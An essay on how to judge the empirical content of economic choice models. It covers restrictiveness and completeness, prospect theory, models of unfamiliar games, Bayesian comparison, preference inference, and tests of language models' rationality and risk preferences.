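Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to an experiment in which 179 people valued 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. People stated each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they considered as good as the gamble. The baseline was the gamble's expected value.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, assumes that people distort both money and probabilities. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues tested, a prize z has the value v(z) = z^α, and a probability p of winning the larger prize receives the weight

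w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The certainty equivalent is the amount of money whose value equals w(p)v(larger prize) + (1 − w(p))v(smaller prize). The parameter γ controls how curved the weighting function is, and δ raises or lowers the function. When all three parameters are 1, the model predicts the expected value.

One of the gambles paid 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 95 per cent and nothing otherwise. Its expected value was 19 francs, but people valued it at 15.16 francs on average. If α and δ are 1 and γ is 0.4, the model gives the 95 per cent chance a weight of only 0.76 and predicts 15.3 francs.

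The rival model was disappointment aversion, which has two parameters. In this model, people put less weight on the better prize because they dislike outcomes below what they expected. The synthetic answers had to lie between the two prizes and respect dominance, meaning that a gamble with better prizes or a higher chance of the larger prize must have a higher value.

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
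|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Prospect theory predicts real answers almost as well as possible, but it would also remove about 72 per cent of the baseline's error on typical synthetic answers. Disappointment aversion rules out more behaviour, including much of what people actually did.

Flexibility doesn't fully explain prospect theory's success, though. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) analysed the same gambles and reports directly comparable errors. On the real answers, prospect theory's average squared error was only 2 above the lowest possible. On the synthetic answers that Fudenberg and colleagues drew, it was about 64. Part of this gap exists because real answers are fairly close to expected value, but prospect theory also removes a larger share of the baseline's error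 on real answers than on synthetic ones.

We can also use the two measures to judge each parameter separately. Adding a parameter can't make a model more restrictive, so it should improve the predictions enough to justify the extra flexibility. Fudenberg and colleagues found that adding γ improves completeness a great deal and reduces restrictiveness only a little, whereas adding δ reduces restrictiveness a lot and improves completeness only a little. A version with only γ is more complete and more restrictive than a version with α and δ. Across the versions they tried, restrictiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.92, although none had more than three parameters.

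Prospect theory's restrictiveness also depends on the type of gamble, rising from 0.28 for gambles with two prizes to 0.57 for a set with three and 0.83 for a set with six. A good fit to gambles with six prizes would therefore be much stronger evidence for the theory than the same fit to gambles with two.

### Models of how people play unfamiliar games

The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model describes how people play a game for the first time. Players at level 0 choose at random, and players at level 1 choose the best response to level 0. Each higher level responds to a mixture of all the levels below it. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so a single parameter τ determines all of them.

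Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on 466 games in which each player had three actions. They used random play as the baseline. In the synthetic data, players took an action at most a third of the time if another action was always better, and at least a third of the time if it was always the best. Because the models predict probabilities, the distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

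They also tested two models with noisy responses, in which the logit rule replaces exact best responses. One has only level 1, and the other has the full hierarchy.

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 0.436 |
| Noisy level 1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 0.971 | 0.729 |

All three models fit synthetic play barely better than the baseline, so their success with real play can't come from flexibility. Noisy level 1 predicts much better than the original hierarchy and is only slightly more flexible. Once responses are noisy, the higher levels add almost nothing.

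Restrictiveness this close to 1 is not very surprising, because the synthetic players' behaviour in one game is unrelated to their behaviour in the next. A model with one or two parameters has little chance of fitting such behaviour across 466 games. The large gap between the model's fit to real play and its fit to synthetic play is more informative than the restrictiveness alone.

A detailed theory doesn't guarantee a good score on either measure. Fudenberg and colleagues also compared models of how many households in 43 Indian villages took up microfinance. A four-parameter model of how news spreads through a village had a restrictiveness of 0.933 and a completeness of 0.066. A simple regression on how well connected the village's leaders were scored higher on both, at 0.976 and 0.258.

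### Including the parameter values that researchers accept

Both measures judge a model by its best-fitting parameter setting. But researchers usually have expectations about the parameters before they see new data. For example, most would expect γ to be well below 1. Einsiedler treats these expectations as part of the theory and represents them with a probability distribution over parameter settings.

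We calculate what Einsiedler calls probabilistic completeness by replacing the error of the best-fitting setting with the average error of settings drawn from this distribution. Suppose earlier studies suggest that d is equally likely to take any value between 0.8 and 0.9. If the average answers to our two questions are 70 and 60, the best-fitting setting is 0.75, which is outside that range, so completeness falls from 0.98 to 0.84.

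Probabilistic restrictiveness has two parts. The first, r_form, measures what the formula can't reach at any setting, in much the same way as before. The second, r_prior, measures how tightly the distribution concentrates the predictions within what the formula can reach. If the distribution spreads its predictions evenly over a fraction q of that range and puts none elsewhere, r_prior is 1 − q. (For other distributions, it is one minus e to the power of minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread.) Einsiedler combines them as

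restrictiveness = 1 − (1 − r_form)(1 − r_prior).

In our example, values of d between 0.8 and 0.9 cover about 13 per cent of the curve's length, so r_prior is 0.87. Einsiedler sets no minimal conditions on the synthetic answers beyond their permitted range, which raises r_form from 0.049 to about 0.15. The combined restrictiveness is 0.89.

For prospect theory, Einsiedler centred the distribution on a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers. The next table gives the results for the 25 gambles. It also covers expected utility, which is prospect theory without the distorted probabilities. The baseline is now the midpoint between the two prizes, so the completeness figures differ from the earlier ones.

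| Theory | Completeness, fitted | Completeness, drawn from the literature | Share kept | Restrictiveness, formula alone | Restrictiveness, with the literature's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% | 0.140 | 0.956 |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% | 0.336 | 0.877 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% | 0.281 | 0.956 |

The formulas exclude little. On this scale, always predicting the midpoint scores 0.25, the most extreme single prediction scores 1, and a theory that requires only dominance scores 0.046. Prospect theory's 0.140 is lower than the 0.28 that Fudenberg and colleagues report mainly because Einsiedler divides by a larger number. Dividing 0.140 by expected value's score on this scale, 0.484, gives 0.29, which matches Fudenberg and colleagues' result without the dominance condition.

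Limiting the parameters to values accepted in the literature excludes much more behaviour and changes how the theories compare. When its parameters are free, prospect theory is the most complete and least restrictive of the three, so its better fit comes with greater flexibility. With those values, it is as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

Expected utility's 85 per cent is less impressive given that expected value, which has no parameters, reaches a completeness of 0.493. The literature's version of expected utility barely improves on that. The 3 per cent for disappointment aversion is imprecise because the estimate behind it, 0.020, has a standard error of 0.136. The true share could be well above a third, or below zero.

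The measure also penalises uncertainty heavily. When Einsiedler drew prospect theory's parameters evenly from their whole permitted range, completeness was −0.495, worse than predicting the midpoint. But averaging the predictions of those settings gave a completeness of 0.811. A researcher who had to make a single forecast before seeing the data would use the average, so the 66 per cent understates how well they could predict with prospect theory.

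A wide distribution may also describe real differences between people, so Einsiedler adds a second version of the measures that compares the predicted spread of answers to each gamble with the actual spread. Under this version, an even distribution of prospect theory's parameters has a completeness of 0.70. The single best-fitting setting has a completeness of only 0.29 because it predicts that everyone gives the same answer to a given gamble.

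Parameter values from the literature worked much less well when the same people valued gambles whose outcomes were losses. Prospect theory's fitted completeness was 0.98, but settings drawn from a distribution adapted to losses scored −0.29. The best fit needed an α of 1.40, and the distribution put only about 2 per cent probability on higher values. Einsiedler attributes this mainly to the two gambles with the largest stakes.

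### Fitting shuffled data

We can also test a model's flexibility by shuffling real data. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, did this with data on the share of people who chose the left-hand gamble in each of 9,831 pairs. Shuffling these shares among the pairs removes any connection between the gambles and the choices. Seror then refitted each model and divided its squared error by that of the best constant prediction. A ratio near 1 means the model isn't flexible enough to fit noise.

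Seror's own model assumes that people switch between twelve simple rules, and that the features of the gambles determine how often they use each one. Its ratio was close to 1. A neural network called Mixture of Theories, which blends several utility and probability-weighting functions, had a ratio of about 0.2, so it could fit most of the variation in meaningless data.

On real data the two models predicted almost equally well, with squared errors of 0.0117 for the rule model and 0.0114 for the network. Seror calculates that the rule model achieves about 97 per cent of the network's improvement over a neural version of expected utility. This treats the network as the best possible predictor, but another machine-learning method had an error of only 0.0096. Measured against that method, the figure would be about 83 per cent. When Seror applied the models to a separate data set without refitting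 them, the rule model still predicted well, while the network's predictions became much worse.

Shuffling avoids the need to invent synthetic answers, because each share appears as often in the shuffled data as in the real data. But the result depends on the amount of data. The rule model has 143 adjustable parameters, and Seror fitted it to about 8,800 pairs at a time. Even an ordinary regression with 143 coefficients would reduce the error on that much shuffled data by less than 2 per cent. A ratio near 1 therefore shows that the model can't memorise this data set, which is weaker than showing that it rules out most conceivable patterns of choice.

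### The Bayesian penalty for flexibility

Bayesian model comparison penalises flexibility without a separate measure of it. It scores a model by its marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the data before anyone fitted its parameters:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where π is the prior distribution over parameter settings θ. A flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible data sets, which leaves less for the one that occurs.

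Suppose someone faces the same choice ten times and takes the later payment eight times. In one model, the probability of taking it is exactly 0.8. In another, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. At its best-fitting setting, the second model fits exactly as well as the first. But the first assigns this result a probability of 0.30, while the second assigns every count from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11, or 0.09, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of 3.3. If the person had taken the later payment five times, the first model would have assigned that result a probability of only 0.026, and the evidence would favour the second by a factor of 3.4.

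Einsiedler's measures share the idea of judging a theory before fitting it, but they average differently. The marginal likelihood averages probabilities, so a model can score well even if only a few settings fit. Probabilistic completeness averages errors, which corresponds to averaging the logarithms of probabilities, so a few bad settings can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two settings, which put the probability of taking the later payment at 0.8 and 0.1. If eight out of ten choices are for the later payment, the average of the two likelihoods is 0.15, half the likelihood under the better setting. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.0003.

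The marginal likelihood also combines fit and flexibility in a single number, so we can't tell whether a poor score comes from bad predictions or vague ones. It requires a full probability model of people's answers, whereas completeness needs only a way to measure errors. Its penalty for flexibility also depends on the data, but we can calculate restrictiveness before running the experiment.

Cross-validation, which tests a fitted model on data not used to fit it, doesn't measure flexibility either. In the first version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) point out that it tends to favour more flexible models as data sets grow. With enough data, even the winding curve would predict held-back answers to our two questions well.

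### The choice of synthetic behaviour

The main objection to restrictiveness is that it depends on which synthetic behaviour the researcher draws, and this can change the ranking of models. Suppose the discounting model is compared with a model in which people ignore the length of the delay and so give the same number for both answers. The model that ignores delay has a restrictiveness of 0.125, whether or not we require the second answer to be no higher than the first. Discounting scores 0.049 with this condition and 0.154 without it. Dropping the condition allows answers such as 10 and 90, which discounting can't come close to, so discounting goes from being the more flexible model to the more restrictive one.

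Fudenberg and colleagues replied in 2020 that researchers face the same problem when they calculate the power of a statistical test, since they must decide which alternatives the test should detect. Researchers have to rely on intuition and prior knowledge for both choices, and Fudenberg and colleagues recommend trying several distributions. In the newer version, they add that with a uniform distribution, researchers have nothing more to choose once the conditions are fixed, so it is harder for them to pick a distribution that produces a convenient result.

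A uniform distribution isn't neutral, however, because it depends on the scale we choose. For example, we might ask what amount today is worth as much as 100 in a year. If we draw the answers uniformly from 0 to 100, half of our synthetic people demand an interest rate above 100 per cent a year. If we drew interest rates uniformly instead, we would get very different answers.

For prospect theory, Fudenberg and colleagues found that the choice made little difference. Dropping the dominance condition raised the theory's restrictiveness only from 0.28 to 0.29, because the errors of the model and the baseline rose together. They also tried 100 slightly different distributions, which gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. All were close to uniform, so the check doesn't cover synthetic people who resemble real ones more closely. For the games, they tightened the limits on bad and good actions almost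 as far as possible, and every model's restrictiveness stayed at or above 0.89.

Einsiedler instead draws from every answer that people could have given and counts dominance as part of what a theory claims. Researchers then don't have to agree on minimal conditions, but a theory gets credit for ruling out behaviour that nobody expected. Fudenberg and colleagues' approach is more useful for measuring what prospect theory adds to dominance, and Einsiedler's is more useful for measuring how much the whole theory rules out.

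## Why a model that explains everything may still be wrong

Comparing the hit rate with the area rules out the explanation that people chose at random, but most rival explanations don't assume random choice. A model can beat chance by a wide margin and still misdescribe how people choose, or fail to predict what they will do next.

### Habits that look like preferences

Suppose a shopper always spends half the budget on tea and half on coffee, whatever they cost. These purchases satisfy GARP on any set of budgets because they maximise t × c within each budget, where t and c are the units of tea and coffee. A random shopper would almost certainly fail a long test, so by comparison with chance, this shopper's choices count as strong evidence for utility maximisation. But the shopper may simply be splitting the budget in half without ever comparing bundles.

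More purchases of the same kind can't distinguish the habit from the utility function, because both lead to the same choices on every budget. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for a set of purchases, so choices that pass GARP will also pass any other test of rationality on the same data.

We need a different kind of question. Suppose tea and coffee both cost 1, the shopper has 10 to spend, and we first give them 4 units of tea. Someone who maximises t × c would buy 3 more units of tea and 7 of coffee, ending up with 7 of each. Someone following the habit would still spend 5 on each.

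Random shoppers can look rational if we see only their average purchases. Gary Becker showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that market demand for a good would fall as its price rises even if every consumer chose at random, because a fixed budget then buys less of it. If shoppers pick points uniformly from the budget line, they spend half the budget on each good on average. The average purchases of a large crowd therefore satisfy GARP, although most individual shoppers would violate it if observed over enough budgets. According to Peck (2004), Becker reached the same conclusion about demand for consumers who ignore prices and try to keep buying what they bought before.

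Becker took this as a defence of standard theory, since markets would behave as the theory predicts however people made decisions. The essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) draws the opposite lesson: if budgets alone make demand fall, we can learn nothing about what people want from it. That seems right for market totals. Individual records are more informative because random choosers do fail the test there, and economists now use Becker's random consumers mainly as the benchmark to beat. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used them this way.

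### Language models on budget tasks

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on a large language model, GPT-3.5. They gave it sets of 25 tasks in which it divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. Depending on the version, the goods were payoffs from two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, and between 81 and 95 of those runs satisfied GARP, while 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated it. Average efficiency was at least 0.997 in every version, higher than people achieved on the same tasks.

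By the standards of the earlier sections, this is a great success for utility maximisation, but the utility functions that Chen and colleagues estimated are suspiciously alike. In all four versions, they are close to √A + √B, where A and B are the amounts of the two goods. Someone with this utility function divides the points in proportion to what each point buys. If a point buys 2 units of A or 1 unit of B, two thirds of the points go to A. The questions stated these exchange rates, so copying the ratio of the two numbers would produce nearly the same choices. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the estimates pool all the runs, but it is more plausible than a coincidental match between preferences over meat and tomatoes and preferences over one's own money and a stranger's.

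We can test an explanation of this kind by changing the wording without changing the budgets. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, GPT-3.5's average efficiency fell to between 0.70 and 0.90. Offering 11 fixed options instead of a free division also lowered it. People's scores fell too, but less. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on phrases that are common in text, such as "50-50 split". That can't be the whole explanation, because an exactly equal split of the points would have satisfied GARP every time.

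Changes of format affected larger models less. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models. The average efficiency of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never fell below 0.994, even when all 25 questions came in one message or the answers were multiple-choice. For a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, putting the risk questions in one message lowered efficiency from 0.98 to 0.74. Steady scores make it less likely that a model is reacting to the format, but it could still be applying a formula consistently.

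*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 language models from 2025 and 2026, partly on choices such as a 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars or a smaller sum for certain. The models often seemed to treat these as maths problems and took the option with the higher expected value. Maximising expected value is perfectly rationalisable, but it hid differences between the models that appeared once the prizes reached about 1,000 dollars.

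A model can also rank options consistently while the strength of its preferences changes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. The models were almost perfectly transitive and respected dominance. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These changes rarely affected the choice unless the model was close to indifferent, so a test with only easy questions would miss them. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason first.

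### Classes that no behaviour can contradict

Some model classes can explain any behaviour. Quantal response equilibrium is one, if the researcher can choose any distribution of errors. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes another very general class, in which utility depends on everything that happens. One such utility function assigns 1 to any complete history of events in which the agent does at every step what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour then maximises utility by construction, even if the agent is a robot that constantly twitches, which is one of Shah's examples.

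The same construction rationalises the choices of the shopper who bought more of whichever drink was more expensive. Those purchases violate GARP only because we treat tea in the first week and tea in the second week as the same good. If utility can depend on the whole two-week record, the shopper never faces the same option twice, so no two choices can conflict.

A similar problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers observe behaviour and infer the reward that it maximises. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. This reward is the counterpart of a constant utility function. Requiring the observed actions to be strictly better than the alternatives rules it out, but usually still allows rewards arbitrarily close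 to zero. Ng and Russell instead looked for the reward that makes the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. The answer is usable, but it depends on the researchers' criterion as well as the behaviour.

#### Preferences and mistakes

The problem gets worse if people may choose badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an explanation into a reward R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour in every situation. Here are four explanations of Ana's choices between sums of money:

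| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money, with steady discounting | Gives too much weight to immediate payments |
| To give exactly the answers she gives | Takes the best option |
| Nothing | Gives the same answers whatever she wants |
| To give the opposite answers | Takes the worst option |

We can construct all four so that they agree on every question, including ones we haven't asked. More data about Ana's choices therefore can't distinguish between them.

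It would be natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't solve the problem. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. From any explanation that fits, a short extra program can work out the behaviour by applying p to R, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a constant. We can also go the other way. Given the behaviour, it takes only a few more lines of program to write down "Ana wants nothing and does this anyway". The complexity of that explanation is therefore at most K(π) + c′, for another constant c′, which puts it within c + c′ of the simplest explanation possible. A realistic account of Ana's wishes and biases contains information that her behaviour alone doesn't, so it will probably be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we also need assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

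#### Restricting the class

Testing models is still useful, because these results concern classes with almost no restrictions. A model has content to the extent that it rules out possible choices. For example, choices can violate GARP because the utility model it tests requires that the same bundle have the same utility every week and that more be better.

A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score, then converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster show that its choices from any one prompt therefore fit a random utility model exactly, with the scores as utilities. The fit would be exact even if the scores were nonsense, so it is no evidence of a preference. The random utility model becomes testable when we also require the utilities to stay the same if the options change places, which is one of the requirements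 the language models didn't fully meet.

A model with enough restrictions to be testable may still be wrong. If we assume that Ana always takes the best option, we can learn her discount factor from her choices, but those choices can't confirm the assumption. We could look for other evidence, for example by explaining that getting 120 in a year instead of 100 now amounts to 20 per cent interest and letting her reconsider. If she changes her answer, her first choice was probably a mistake, though this assumes that her considered answer is a better guide to what she wants. Andrews makes a related point that a language model that satisfies every axiom of rational choice has a well-defined utility function, but that function could be terrible.

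### When the standard model fits too

Utility maximisation is often the default in economics. If it can explain some behaviour, many economists see no need for a model of bounded rationality, in which people use simple rules or misread their information. In *Bounded Rationality and Industrial Organization* (2011), Ran Spiegler argues against replacing a bounded-rationality model merely because a standard model also fits the behaviour.

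"The Market for Quacks" shows why the choice matters. Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they pay a healer. Each patient hears one story about each of two healers and one about doing nothing, and assumes that each option would turn out for them as it did in the story. If fees are low, patients pay when the story about doing nothing is bad and at least one healer's story is good, which happens 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent of the time.

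A standard model can produce the same sales as the market for quacks. Suppose patients know exactly what will help them, half would recover without treatment, and each healer can cure a random half of patients. The share who need a healer and can find one who will cure them is again 37.5 per cent. In this version the healers do a great deal of good, whereas in the market for quacks every fee is wasted. If we adopt the standard model by default, we endorse the market without any evidence that the treatments work.

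The two models make different predictions about other data. In the standard model, everyone who pays recovers, but in the market for quacks only half do. Publishing recovery rates should also put the quacks out of business, while well-informed patients would make the same choices as before.

Models of bounded rationality need the same scrutiny. In the dress experiment, for example, a model of limited attention also fitted the choices of people who might have been rational apart from one mistake.

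### What the compatible set leaves open

Even with the right model, we may learn little about someone's next choice. In her first two choices, Ana preferred 100 now to 120 in a year, and 130 in a year to 100 now. If the present-bias model is true, bd, the weight on a payment in a year, must be between 0.769 and 0.833. If neither b nor d can exceed 1, d could be anything from 0.769 to 1.

| New question | Ana waits if | Prediction |
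|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 140 in a year | bd is above 0.714 | waits |
| 100 now or 125 in a year | bd is above 0.8 | none |
| 100 now or 115 in a year | bd is above 0.870 | takes the 100 |
| 100 in a year or 110 in two years | d is above 0.909 | none |

If we reported only one best-fitting pair of values, such as b = 0.9 and d = 0.9, we would seem to have an answer to all four questions. It is more honest to report how many new questions have the same predicted answer under every compatible setting.

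The table also helps us decide what to ask Ana next. Offering her 140 would test the model, because taking the 100 instead would contradict it. Neither answer to an offer of 125 could contradict the model, but either would roughly halve the range of bd.

#### Measuring how precise the predictions are

Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how precise predictions are for people whose choices no single ranking can explain. They mainly used two methods that drop conflicting comparisons instead of modelling the mistakes. The simpler one, proposed by Bernheim and Rangel, ranks x above y if the person has chosen x when y was available but never y when x was available. The predicted choices from each menu are the options that no other option on the menu outranks.

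The commuter takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, and takes A when all three routes are open. This method ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked because the commuter has taken each when the other was open. It therefore predicts a single route unless only A and C are open.

These predictions can't contradict the choices they come from, so the hit rate is always 100 per cent. Only the area varies, which here is the share of each menu that the method allows. Bouacida and Martin score each menu as one minus that share and average the scores.

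The data came from 102 students who chose payment plans from every possible menu of two sets of four plans, and 54 of them chose inconsistently. For those 54, the simpler method scored 0.46, compared with 0.58 if it had always predicted a single plan. It allowed 1.32 plans per menu on average. The other method, the transitive core, scored 0.44.

The simpler method isn't this precise for every set of choices. It ranked 80 per cent of the pairs of plans for these students, but for someone choosing at random it would rank only a third on average. Whichever plan that person took from a pair, the method would rank the pair only if they never took the other plan from the two menus of three and one menu of four that contain both. The chance of that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/3.

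Bouacida and Martin also analysed ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households, all of which were inconsistent at some point. The methods scored 0.95 and 0.94, out of a possible 0.96. These scores are less impressive than they look, because each menu contained only bundles that the same household bought at some time. The methods could narrow down which of these bundles a household would buy, but they weren't tested on predicting whether it would buy one it had never bought before.

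Precise predictions don't establish what is best for someone either. The simpler method ranks route B above route C for the commuter, but C could be their favourite if they sometimes overlook routes.

### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists have debated the value of a good fit since Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler published *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* in 2000. Roberts and Pashler argued that it is a mistake to believe a theory with free parameters just because it fits the data closely. Readers also need to know which results the theory couldn't have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was ever likely. They added that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

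Even after we subtract the area, it matters how likely people were to make the choices the model rules out. Ordinary discounting rules out taking 90 in a year over 100 now, but hardly anyone would do that, whichever theory is true. Someone choosing at random would do it half the time. If we added ten questions like this to an experiment, the area would shrink by a factor of about a thousand, and the model would appear far more successful even though the test would be no harder. We can avoid this by asking questions for which serious rival theories predict different answers.

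Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that developing a theory should begin, though not end, with a good fit, and gave six examples of theories that had started this way. Roberts and Pashler found fault with the three from psychology. They answered that the other three, including Kepler's, supported their own view, because the data could clearly have contradicted those theories. Rodgers and Rowe are right that fit is a useful first test, since a theory that can't describe existing data rarely deserves an expensive new experiment. But passing that test adds little support for a theory unless it could easily have failed.

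### Predicting choices that the model hasn't seen

A simple next step is to fit the model to some choices, predict the rest, and compare the result with a baseline. If a discounting model predicts 18 of 20 held-out choices correctly and guessing "waits" every time would have got 17, the model beats the baseline by only one choice.

Testing a model on held-out choices can show that it captures a real pattern even when few people's choices fit it exactly. Andrews describes work by Aguiar and Kashaev, who substantially improved a general forecasting program's predictions of consumers' choices by training it on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP. But if the held-out questions resemble those used to fit the model, this test can't distinguish a preference from a habit, such as always spending half the budget on tea.

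#### Recovering known parameters

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, we can check whether the questions can reveal it. We choose a setting, simulate the answers it implies, fit the model to them and see whether we get the same setting back.

Suppose we simulate someone with b = 0.9 and d = 0.9 and ask only Ana's first two questions. The answers fit any b from 0.769 to 1, so we couldn't tell strong present bias from none. Now suppose we find the smallest whole amount for which this person would wait. They would give up 100 now for 124 in a year, but not for 123. They would give up 100 in a year for 112 in two years, but not for 111. These answers together put b between 0.895 and 0.911.

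Buchanan and Foster did something similar with a real decision-maker, a language model they trained to have a particular attitude to risk. Its measured choices closely matched the target. Success in such a test shows that the method can measure the parameter when the model is true, but not that the model is true of anyone else.

#### Fitting rival models to each other's data

We can also simulate choices from each rival model and fit all the models to every simulated data set. Because we know which model produced each data set, we can check whether the experiment could identify the right one. In the example of the three routes to work, we can calculate the results exactly. The table assumes that each model's simulated commuters are spread evenly over the data sets that model allows.

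| True model | Rational choice explains | Shortlisting explains | Limited attention explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortlisting | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Limited attention | 25% | 50% | 100% |

If we choose whichever model explains the most commuters, limited attention wins or ties every time, even when everyone is rational. Choosing the strictest model that explains each person works better, and identifies all the rational commuters but only half of those who follow either of the other models.

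Adding a fourth route helps far more than adding commuters. With choices from all 11 menus, the same rule identifies 91 per cent of people who use shortlisting and at least 96 per cent of those with limited attention. Real people's choices won't be spread evenly over the possible data sets, so researchers should repeat the exercise with the rankings and habits they expect.

### Moving to new people and new questions

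A more demanding test is to fit a model in one setting and use it in another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) does this with data on how much different groups of people would accept instead of a two-prize gamble. It compares expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

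The machine-learning methods did slightly better for most groups when each method was fitted and tested on the same group. In the transfer test, each method was fitted to some groups and used to predict the answers of another. Its error was divided by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group, so a ratio of 1 means that the transferred method matched that lowest error.

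| Method | 5th percentile of the ratio | 95th percentile of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Both methods can transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest sometimes makes much larger errors. These seem to come more from new gambles than from new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had valued the same gambles, the ranges for all the methods were nearly identical, so the forest's flexibility alone doesn't explain the errors. An ordinary held-out test uses the same kinds of gamble throughout, so it could favour the method that is less reliable on other kinds.

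Whether a failure to transfer counts against a theory depends on which settings the theory was meant to cover. Einsiedler calls these settings the theory's scope and treats scope as part of the theory. Prospect theory is meant to describe both gains and losses, so its performance on losses counts. A theory meant only for gains isn't tested on losses, but it gets no credit for explaining them either.

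Transfer to a different kind of behaviour is harder still. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models that take more risks in lotteries also give riskier advice. They asked the models for advice on 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to start a new career, and had another model judge which replies were riskier. They kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough to give meaningful scores.

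A model's lottery choices didn't predict how risky its advice was, even with large prizes, but its answers to a survey about activities such as skydiving did. The survey results also roughly predicted the advice of five newer models. Among 254 people who rated replies to their own dilemmas, the survey again predicted whether they preferred the riskier advice, and lottery choices did not. The evidence about language models is weaker than 29 cases would suggest, because models from the same company tend to behave alike. Still, a utility function could explain every lottery choice that one of these models makes without helping to predict what the model would tell someone thinking of quitting their job.
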